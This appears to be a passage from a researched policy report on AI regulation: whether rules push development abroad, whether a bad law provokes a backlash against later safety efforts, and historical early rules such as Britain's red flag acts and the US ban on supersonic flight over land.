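A company can register its headquarters in another country, though this may change little beyond its address. It can move its researchers, which is harder because they have homes, families and colleagues nearby. It can rent computers abroad for a training run. Investors can back foreign start-ups instead of domestic ones. A company can also stay where it is and sell a product everywhere except in the country with the rule. Even if nobody moves, foreign competitors can overtake the domestic companies that the rule has slowed, and the country can lose its lead in the market.

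Pushing development abroad is a bigger problem for laws against catastrophic risk than for laws about how people use AI locally. If a company stops selling biased hiring software in Colorado, the state loses a product, but its job seekers get the protection that the legislature intended. But if a developer moves a dangerous training run to another country, Coloradans are no safer than before.

### How much protection is left

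Suppose a country's developers create a risk of 100, and a rule halves the risk from any work that stays. If a fifth of the work moves abroad and is as dangerous there as it was before the rule, the remaining risk is 0.8 × 50 + 20 = 60. The rule has removed 40 instead of 50, so leakage is 20%.

Work may also become more dangerous when it moves, for instance because less careful developers take it over. Let s be the fraction by which the rule cuts the risk of work that stays, m the share of work that moves, and k the number by which moving multiplies its danger. The remaining risk, as a share of the original, is

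(1 − m)(1 − s) + m·k.

The table uses a rule that halves the risk of work that stays. Without the rule, the risk would be 100.

| Share of work that moves | Equally dangerous abroad | 1.5 times as dangerous | 3 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 60 | 75 |
| 20% | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 40% | 70 | 90 | 150 |

Total risk rises when m is greater than s/(s + k − 1). This can't happen if the work is no more dangerous abroad. If it is 1.5 times as dangerous, a rule that halves the risk does net harm only when more than half of the work leaves, but a rule that cuts the risk by 10% does net harm once about 17% leaves. A rule therefore does the most harm when it improves safety only slightly but is burdensome enough to drive companies abroad.

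If a fifth of the work stops instead of moving abroad, the remaining risk is 40, which is lower than the rule was meant to achieve. The country loses whatever good that work would have done, and this loss belongs with the costs c and C in the break-even condition. But work that stops is not leakage, so evidence that a law reduced some activity doesn't show that the activity went abroad.

### Investment and apps after the EU's data protection law

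The GDPR is the most closely studied case. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement began in May 2018. It subtracted the American change from the European one to remove anything that affected both places equally. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

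Their published version covers a longer period, from January 2014 to April 2019. Its main result, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), is a 26.1% relative fall in the number of monthly deals. The fall was about 31% for the ventures most dependent on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results.

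These figures can't show where the money went. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two. If the investor cancels the Berlin deal and backs no other company, the gap grows by only one.

A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined which investors had pulled back. EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in the United States. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared data-intensive industries with others, and found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors but no European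 partner. Some American money did retreat, and the earlier version suggests, as a conjecture, that promising start-ups may eventually follow it out of the EU.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman goes further than this evidence allows when he claims in *Regulating AI* that the EU's "more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there". He cites the first venture study, but that study is about a privacy law, and even its published data end two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

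The largest estimated effect is on mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that were never launched would have included successes as well as failures, since developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will be popular. Janßen and colleagues estimated from a model of the market that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

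Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the cause of the drop. Google had begun removing large numbers of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no comparable drop. The researchers accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but think the estimate of a third is probably too high. The developers' answers support a smaller effect, though the survey missed anyone who had already left the business.

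Even if the law caused all these exits, they would not count as relocation, because the apps and the privacy risk they posed disappeared instead of moving abroad. The GDPR covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, so a developer who moved from Berlin to Boston would still have to obey it to keep European users.

### AI products that reached Europe late

For AI itself, the most systematic evidence concerns product launches. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong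 evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data end.

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States and that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. The delay for OpenAI's video generator Sora was less than three months, according to Euronews (2025). Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available. GovAI found one case, in which they waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, although European developers could build products with it from the first day.

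Companies also have reasons to blame regulators for delays of their own making. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, although Europeans could use it on Macs. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple had proposed to phase in access for other assistants over 18 months, with safeguards for users' data. The European Commission called this a request for an exemption and refused. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman as saying the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only". In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a German report from November, mobiFlip suspects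 that the software wasn't ready and expects a European launch in spring 2027.

Whoever is right about Siri, none of these delays moved development out of Europe. American companies built the products in the United States and sold them late in the EU. Europeans lost some months of use, but in the meantime they could learn from other people's problems, which is a benefit if Gans is right about how people discover harms.

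Evidence about European developers is thinner. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trade group's survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. A company that finishes a product late may lose customers to a foreign rival that finishes sooner, but that is different from moving abroad.

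### Rules that follow the product

Many technology laws apply based on where a company's customers are, not where the company is, so moving doesn't free it from them. The EU AI Act covers a developer in any country that places a model on the European market, so a developer can avoid the law only by giving up European customers. The head of one AI data firm told Fortune (2025) that the market is too big for most companies to do that.

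Such a law may also change what companies do elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy those rules. The de facto effect depends on how much it costs a company to make a separate version for Europe. Apple could leave one feature out of European iPhones, but a developer is much less likely to train a frontier model twice. If European law makes the developer test and fix a model before release, Americans will probably get the safer model too.

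CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that few other countries have copied the EU's AI Act, although EU laws on privacy and competition spread around the globe. Companies might be quicker to follow the Act. Smaller markets have less influence over companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so a developer that disliked a British rule would lose less by leaving.

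A law based on sales doesn't cover models that developers keep to themselves, and it works badly against open-weight models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) concludes that the AI Act already applies to such models on paper, and that the EU should put duties on the platforms that distribute them, such as Hugging Face.

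### The China objection

In American debates, the place with weaker rules is usually China. Law & Liberty's *Winning the AI Race* warns that premature regulation could help China gain "a commanding lead", with Chinese companies discovering the best medicines and the Chinese military building the best drones. This could happen even if no American company moved abroad, as long as Chinese developers were close behind and kept going while a rule slowed the Americans.

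American and Chinese models are fairly close in capability. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in June 2026 CEPS put the lag between leading closed models and open ones at about six months. It also cites a 3.3% gap on a public leaderboard, reported in Stanford's AI Index. The true American lead may be larger, because American companies do not release everything they build. Anthropic, for example, at first shared its Mythos model only with selected organizations.

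A rule that adds a few weeks of paperwork would leave most of a six-month lead intact. A mandatory wait of the kind Amodei proposes could shorten the lead more. If it bound only American developers, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits could use up the lead. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American releases, because the waits would delay those releases too. Losing the lead could also raise the total risk, since CEPS finds that Chinese open models come with weaker safeguards, which would make k greater than 1.

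But China does regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes binding rules from July 2023 that require security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu had to delay its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. Law & Liberty cites China's approval of more than forty models as a sign of strength but doesn't mention that Chinese companies needed that approval. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks.

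China's AI rules weaken the claim that the country will race ahead unregulated, but they don't show that it would match an American slowdown. The 2023 rules are largely about political content and exempt research that companies don't offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could follow them fully without limiting how dangerous a model it trains.

The two governments have begun to address this in talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always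 under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported no such commitment in the written statements.

The talks have not yet limited what either country may build, but they are evidence against the assumption that China would never agree to a limit. As of December 2026, the China objection is a weak argument against disclosure and audits, but a serious one against a long slowdown that only American companies have to observe.

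### State laws, national laws and international agreements

A company can leave a state more easily than a country, but the move may do less to free it from regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. To avoid the bill, a company would have to stop doing business in California, which has more than a tenth of the American population. A state rule is much easier to avoid if it depends on where a company trains its models, because a developer can use a data centre in Texas without moving its staff.

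An American federal law would be harder to avoid, since most frontier developers have their staff, investors and computers in the United States. Federal power over these developers already affects users abroad. CEPS reports that in 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, federal officials had both models taken offline worldwide. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. Since American companies are unlikely to leave, the main danger of a federal law is that foreign competitors will catch up.

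An international agreement would reduce the risk that rules push development abroad, and one between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. Work could then move only to countries outside the agreement or to secret projects in member countries. Secret projects might be especially dangerous because nobody outside could check their safeguards. The agreement would therefore need inspections or some other way to detect large training runs.

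A rule that Congress passes in 2030 will push as much AI development abroad as the same rule passed today, unless other countries have adopted similar rules by then. Those countries may be waiting for Congress to act first. New York and Illinois had California's law to copy, and American negotiators would find it easier to ask China for limits that American companies already observe.

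## Whether a bad rule discredits later safety efforts

A badly aimed rule might do its worst damage after its repeal, if the experience leaves lawmakers unwilling to try again. Backlash is political resistance that a rule or campaign provokes and that makes later rules harder to pass. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that it had already begun. He doubted that campaigns for safety laws in the two years since ChatGPT's release had made a comprehensive law much more likely by, say, 2028. The campaigns had drawn attention to the danger, but he expected smaller accidents to do that anyway. The campaigns had also left safety advocates with an organized and well-funded opposition.

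### Four routes to a backlash

A safety law or campaign could provoke a backlash in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it makes a later rule less likely | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule visibly fails | People conclude that AI rules don't work | Lawmakers cite the failure when they vote against a new bill |
| Warnings do not come true | Officials stop believing the people who gave them | Officials who heard the old warnings respond less to new ones than officials who did not |
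| Opponents organize | They keep their donors, staff and arguments for the next bill | Opposition grows more after the bill than it does in similar industries that faced no such bill |
| The issue becomes partisan | Lawmakers vote with their party, whatever the bill contains | A gap between the parties opens in votes and polls after the campaign |

No AI safety law has yet failed in a way the public would notice. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Its main known fault is a compute threshold that leaves out many of the strongest models, and California officials have responded by recommending stricter rules. A worse failure is possible. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". People who had trusted such a law would probably be angrier if a small model then caused harm. Leicht adds that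 laws against future dangers start out unpopular, because companies get the paperwork at once while nobody's life noticeably improves.

### The warnings about pathogens

Leicht's example of a warning that backfired is the claim that AI could help people make biological weapons. Advocates stressed this danger because politicians could easily picture it, and some officials came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When tests suggested that AI at the time gave little help, he writes, the advocates who had relied on this argument lost credibility. Most had worded their warnings carefully, but the qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage.

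Tests from January 2024 fit his account. The research institute RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI gave related tasks to 50 biologists and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The results changed within eighteen months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. That September, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the companies' own reports as evidence of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

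Neither company had shown that its model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work. In a randomized trial that summer, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The warnings of 2023 were therefore early, but later evidence has neither refuted nor fully confirmed them.

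It is also unclear how much credibility the advocates lost. Leicht names no official who stopped listening, and legislators still address the danger of biological weapons in their laws. SB 53 counts expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a law meant to prevent disasters such as a biological attack. But the disclosure and audits these laws require are fairly cheap, so the votes don't show whether officials would believe a warning if acting on it were expensive.

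Opponents of regulation do cite other warnings that have not come true. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argues for a moratorium on state AI laws partly on the grounds that speculation and misinformation have inflated fears of superintelligence, mass unemployment and AI-generated falsehoods. But opponents would probably have made this argument whatever safety advocates had said about pathogens.

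### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the best place to look for a backlash, because its legislature passed an ambitious bill in 2024 and tried again a year later. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm and submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold the companies liable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024.

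Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he faulted the bill for ignoring whether people used a model in risky settings, and asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with the bill's author, Wiener, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. At the same time, he announced a group of experts to advise on a better approach. As Tech Policy Press recounts, the group published its final report in June 2025, Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, to match the report more closely, and Newsom signed it in September.

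Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the legislature left out or weakened the second time.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Safety duties before training starts | Yes | No, duties apply mainly at deployment |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
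| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

#### The opposition that remained

Leicht saw SB 1047 as a cause of lasting resistance. Many critics kept opposing the bill even after Wiener made substantial concessions. Leicht predicted that they would be more effective next time because they already knew one another and had learned which arguments worked.

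He was only partly right. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes companies lobbying against SB 53 more quietly, mostly in Wiener's office. They complained of needless paperwork and a patchwork of state laws. Legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold, but the bill passed. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED.

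The clearest sign of organized resistance is the industry's political fund, Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that two of its backers, Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway, had campaigned against SB 1047. But the fund's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that, with its affiliates, spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections and won almost all its races. One of Leading the Future's founders had been Fairshake's spokesman. With that example and more money at stake every year, AI companies might well have started such a fund without SB 1047.

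#### The law that followed

There is better evidence that SB 1047 prepared the way for SB 53. The veto led directly to the expert group, whose report shaped the new bill. Transformer notes that, apart from legal liability, the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, even though one of the experts, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act also drew on the vetoed bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said the debate had forced the companies to be specific about what protections they could offer, though he had an obvious interest in finding some success in a defeat.

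Some opponents of SB 1047 objected to its breadth more than to the idea of a safety law. Dean Ball supported the veto in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* but suggested splitting the bill into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 included the whistleblower and transparency measures, and Ball later said that its limits didn't mean it wasn't worth doing. Within weeks of the veto, John Bailey wrote in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer* (2024) that it could lead to more pragmatic policy and that the debate had alerted policymakers to what AI might do.

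SB 1047 probably gave its opponents practice in working together and gave California a draft to improve. Safety advocates ended up with a weaker law, SB 53, but some of the provisions they lost soon reappeared. Illinois enacted a requirement for independent audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, and California's recommendations of November 2026 included the power to order an emergency shutdown.

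SB 1047 can't show what happens after a bad rule takes effect, because Newsom vetoed it. No company spent money complying with it, and no accident exposed its faults. If he had signed it, the law might have produced real costs for opponents to cite, or two years of audits for supporters to learn from.

### The campaign against state laws

Backlash would do more damage in Washington, because Congress can preempt, or override, every state's laws at once. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was the most direct attempt to do so. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and its opponents ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right to Elizabeth Warren on the left. Leicht thinks the contest was much closer than the vote suggests. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were promoting similar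 language again by November.

President Trump then acted without Congress, in steps that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a team solely to fight the states' AI laws in court. It also barred states whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would put little burden on companies. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes that a president or an agency has this power, and none of these measures is a statute.

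According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and Republicans were among the sponsors. The bills were narrower than earlier ones that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed. Many dealt with chatbots and children, or with how employers use AI. This looks more like a change in targets than a retreat from regulation, though it is hard to know how many broader bills legislators decided not to write.

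Congress has also moved towards the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the same subjects that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover. In November, however, Trahan called for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Wiener had already suggested SB 53 as a national standard, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

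Supporters of waiting can fairly say that hasty state laws gave the campaign against state AI laws its strongest examples. Trump complains that states are passing too many rules, and federal officials cite Colorado's act, which the state has since replaced, as their example of a bad state law. A federal ban would remove good state laws along with bad ones, so one state's mistake could lead to other states losing their protections.

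But no state had passed a frontier law when the 2025 moratorium was proposed, so such laws cannot have caused it. Colorado's act and the many bills then pending may have contributed, as did the industry's wish for light rules everywhere. Attempts at preemption have also provoked resistance, and as of December 2026 none had led Congress to override a state law.

### What voters want and what officials fear

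Companies and the White House may resist AI rules while voters want more of them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 people in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

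These answers are evidence against a backlash among voters. But they don't measure support for any particular law, and people who think AI is moving too fast may still doubt that the government can slow it sensibly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of those polled trusted neither.

The poll shows some sign of a partisan divide, but not a deep one. 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, against 54% of Republicans. Because the poll was taken only once, it can't show whether safety campaigns widened this gap. After the veto, Ball warned that AI safety might become "just another generic left-wing cause" if its advocates allied themselves with unions and campaigners against disinformation. More than a hundred members of the actors' union had supported SB 1047, and some of them dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. But the bill's supporters wrote on Astral Codex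 Ten that Elon Musk's support made it harder to dismiss as a project of Democrats who wanted to crush progress. The nearly unanimous vote in Illinois suggests that state legislators, at least, had not divided along party lines by 2026.

Public anger may not help pass the laws that safety advocates want most. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day in November 2026. Ball told Transformer he doubted that requiring AI companies to disclose how they limit biological risks would make the average American trust them more. Politicians could satisfy many voters with laws on data centres, jobs and children's chatbots without addressing catastrophic risk.

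Campaign money may influence politicians even when it doesn't persuade voters. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters punish politicians for regulating AI. But the amount spent against Bores may still deter state legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

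The industry became more cautious after that race. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance and industry observers he interviewed thought the funds had realized how unpopular AI was. Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost. But Democrats did well nationwide, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue, so these defeats are weak evidence about AI.

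### If an accident comes first

Advocates of early regulation reply that an accident with no law in force could discredit safety institutions more than a bad law would. Voters would ask what regulators had been doing, and might not trust the same officials to write the rules that followed.

Aviation offers a partial parallel. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China, the EU and other governments grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, although foreign regulators had usually followed its lead. The accidents damaged the FAA's reputation, but they also led Congress to pass a law giving it more control over manufacturers.

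Leicht's case for patience relies on this second effect. He thinks advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible and harder for opponents to dismiss. Meanwhile, they could have focused on building up government bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, which had gained expertise while making few enemies. He concedes that his view is less persuasive if AI's abilities jump suddenly, without large accidents as warnings along the way. The 737 MAX shows another weakness in his advice, which is that an institute with experts but no powers could take the blame for a disaster it could not prevent.

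The break-even condition can include this possibility. Suppose an early accident lowers the chance of an adequate later rule by a. A well-aimed early rule prevents the accident and therefore this loss as well. If both the early and the later harm are very large and equal, acting is better when

**e·d·(1 + a) > (1 − e)·b.**

With e at 50% and d at 30%, waiting is better without a in the calculation if the backlash, b, exceeds 30%. If a is 40%, b has to exceed 42%. If accidents make good laws more likely rather than less, a is negative and a smaller backlash would justify waiting.

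### How large the backlash might be

Nobody can observe b directly, because measuring it means comparing the laws that followed a bad rule with the laws that would have followed without it. The American record makes some values of b more plausible than others, but it isn't enough to calculate an exact one.

For a state bill that fails to become law, b appears small and may be negative, since California passed a related law within a year. There is little evidence about bad state laws that do take effect. Colorado replaced its act before the main duties applied, and other states kept legislating. In the example where e is 50%, d is 30% and accidents have no effect, such a law would justify waiting only if it lowered the chance of an adequate later rule by more than 30 percentage points. If it could do this only by provoking a federal ban, it would have to make the ban more than 30 points more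 likely. That is hard to believe of any one state's law, since every attempt in Congress since July 2025 has failed.

A bad federal law could cause a larger backlash than a bad state law. When Colorado's act ran into trouble, legislators in Illinois could still pass a different one. If Congress passed a law that failed and also overrode the states, no state could try something better until Congress revisited the subject.

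The value of b also has an upper limit, because a backlash cannot destroy more than the chance that existed before it. If lawmakers who wait have only a 40% chance of writing an adequate rule, b cannot exceed 40%. Such doubts about later laws also raise the value of a well-aimed early rule. With e at 50%, d at 30% and very large, equal harms, acting is better if later lawmakers' chance of writing an adequate rule is below 65%, whatever the size of the backlash. If early lawmakers aim well only 20% of the time, that threshold drops to 26%. Fear of a backlash is therefore a good reason to wait mainly if one expects early laws to be bad and later ones to be good.

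## Early rules that outlasted their reasons

People who favour waiting often cite five examples as historical evidence that early laws tend to be bad: Britain's red flag act, the American ban on supersonic flight over land, Europe's rules on genetically modified crops, the regulation of nuclear power, and a California fire test for furniture. These examples support waiting only if the rules went wrong because lawmakers acted too soon. A rule can also go wrong because lawmakers chose a poor test, nobody revised it, or an industry defended it, and starting later would not necessarily have prevented any of that.

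| Rule | Adopted | Changed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limits on road locomotives | 1865 | 1896 | 31 |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Replacement proposed in 2026 | 53 so far |
| European approval of genetically modified crops | 1990 | Partial exemption from 2028 | 38 |
| California's flame test for furniture foam | 1975 | 2013 | 38 |

Nuclear power has no row because its costs came from a great many separate requirements, not from one rule.

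### Britain's red flag

Steam engines were already hauling loads on British roads when Parliament began to regulate them. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited them to 10 miles per hour, or 5 in towns, and required a crew of two, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. The act of 1865 cut the limits to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns. It also required a third person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help them with their horses.

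The engines weighed several tons and shared narrow roads with nervous animals. People expected fatal accidents, frightened horses and blocked lanes, and the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts* says all of these soon happened. Parliament may also have wanted to protect the engines' competitors. Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, describes intense lobbying by carriage operators and the railways, and *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, says the original purpose was to protect the railways from steam coaches. Parliament could have had both motives, since a rule that prevents accidents can also help competitors.

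Parliament dropped the national requirement for a red flag in 1878, although local authorities could still insist on one, and somebody still had to walk in front of vehicles. According to Motor Sport's *Red Flag*, the first London to Brighton run, on 14 November 1896, marked the start of a new law, not the end of the red flag act, as is commonly believed. The new law reclassified vehicles under three tons as "light locomotives" and freed them from the old restrictions, while heavy engines stayed under tighter rules.

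The acts can have delayed petrol cars by ten years at most, because Karl Benz patented his only in 1886. Traffic in Towns dates the first Benz on British roads to 1888 and suggests the acts stopped the invention from taking root "for a few years". Marsden quotes a much larger claim, that the 1865 act stopped innovation in powered road transport for more than a quarter of a century. That can be true only of steam. Light steam carriages existed by 1860, when the Earl of Caithness drove one through the Scottish Highlands. Perhaps somebody would have developed them under a higher speed limit, but French makers, who faced no red flag act, sold few steam carriages in the 1870s and 1880s.

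Britain's late start in petrol cars may have had causes other than the law. Steam technology worked well there, coal was cheap, and the market was much smaller than the American one. None of this explains why France did so much better, so the law may still have contributed. Motoring recovered from the delay, and by 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

The 1865 act regulated machines that had been on the roads for decades, so it was not premature. It became a bad law some twenty years later, when its definition, written for traction engines, also covered a much lighter car. Nevada's first definition of a driverless car had a similar fault, but the state corrected it quickly because manufacturers complained. Britain had no car industry to complain until Harry Lawson bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895 and lobbied for a new law. He and his allies could also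 point to light cars already running in France and Germany, evidence they would not have had if every country had passed the same act.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The officials who banned supersonic flight had unusually good evidence. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged for military jets to fly faster than sound over Oklahoma City for six months, producing about 1,250 sonic booms. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. Tests over other cities also broke windows and provoked protests.

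In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special permission. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to replace the ban, explains why. The FAA wanted to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground and had no objection to speed itself. But researchers could not identify a boom level that people would accept, and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited to enforce one, so the agency restricted speed instead.

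Speed was a good proxy for sonic booms with the aircraft of 1973, but FAA officials foresaw that it might not remain one. They wrote that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible, and they created the special permits partly so that someone could prove it.

Their mistake was to give the rule no noise limit and no review date, so an engineer with an idea for a quieter aircraft had no number to design towards. The FAA reopened its supersonic noise rules several times from 1986 onwards, but mainly to deal with takeoff and landing. It withdrew a 1990 proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2003 NASA and Northrop Grumman flew a fighter with a reshaped nose and showed that an aircraft's shape can soften its boom, but the ban did not change.

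In February 2025, Boom Supersonic, a start-up in Colorado, provided the proof that officials had imagined. Its test aircraft demonstrated that a plane flying only slightly faster than sound, high up and in the right weather, produces shock waves that bend upwards before they reach the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts. The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal in July 2026. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 if the sudden rise in air pressure on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 1.94 pounds per square foot, nearly eighteen times the proposed limit.

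In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one, on takeoff and landing noise, by mid-2027, according to its page *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*. The 1973 ban remains in force until the new rule replaces it.

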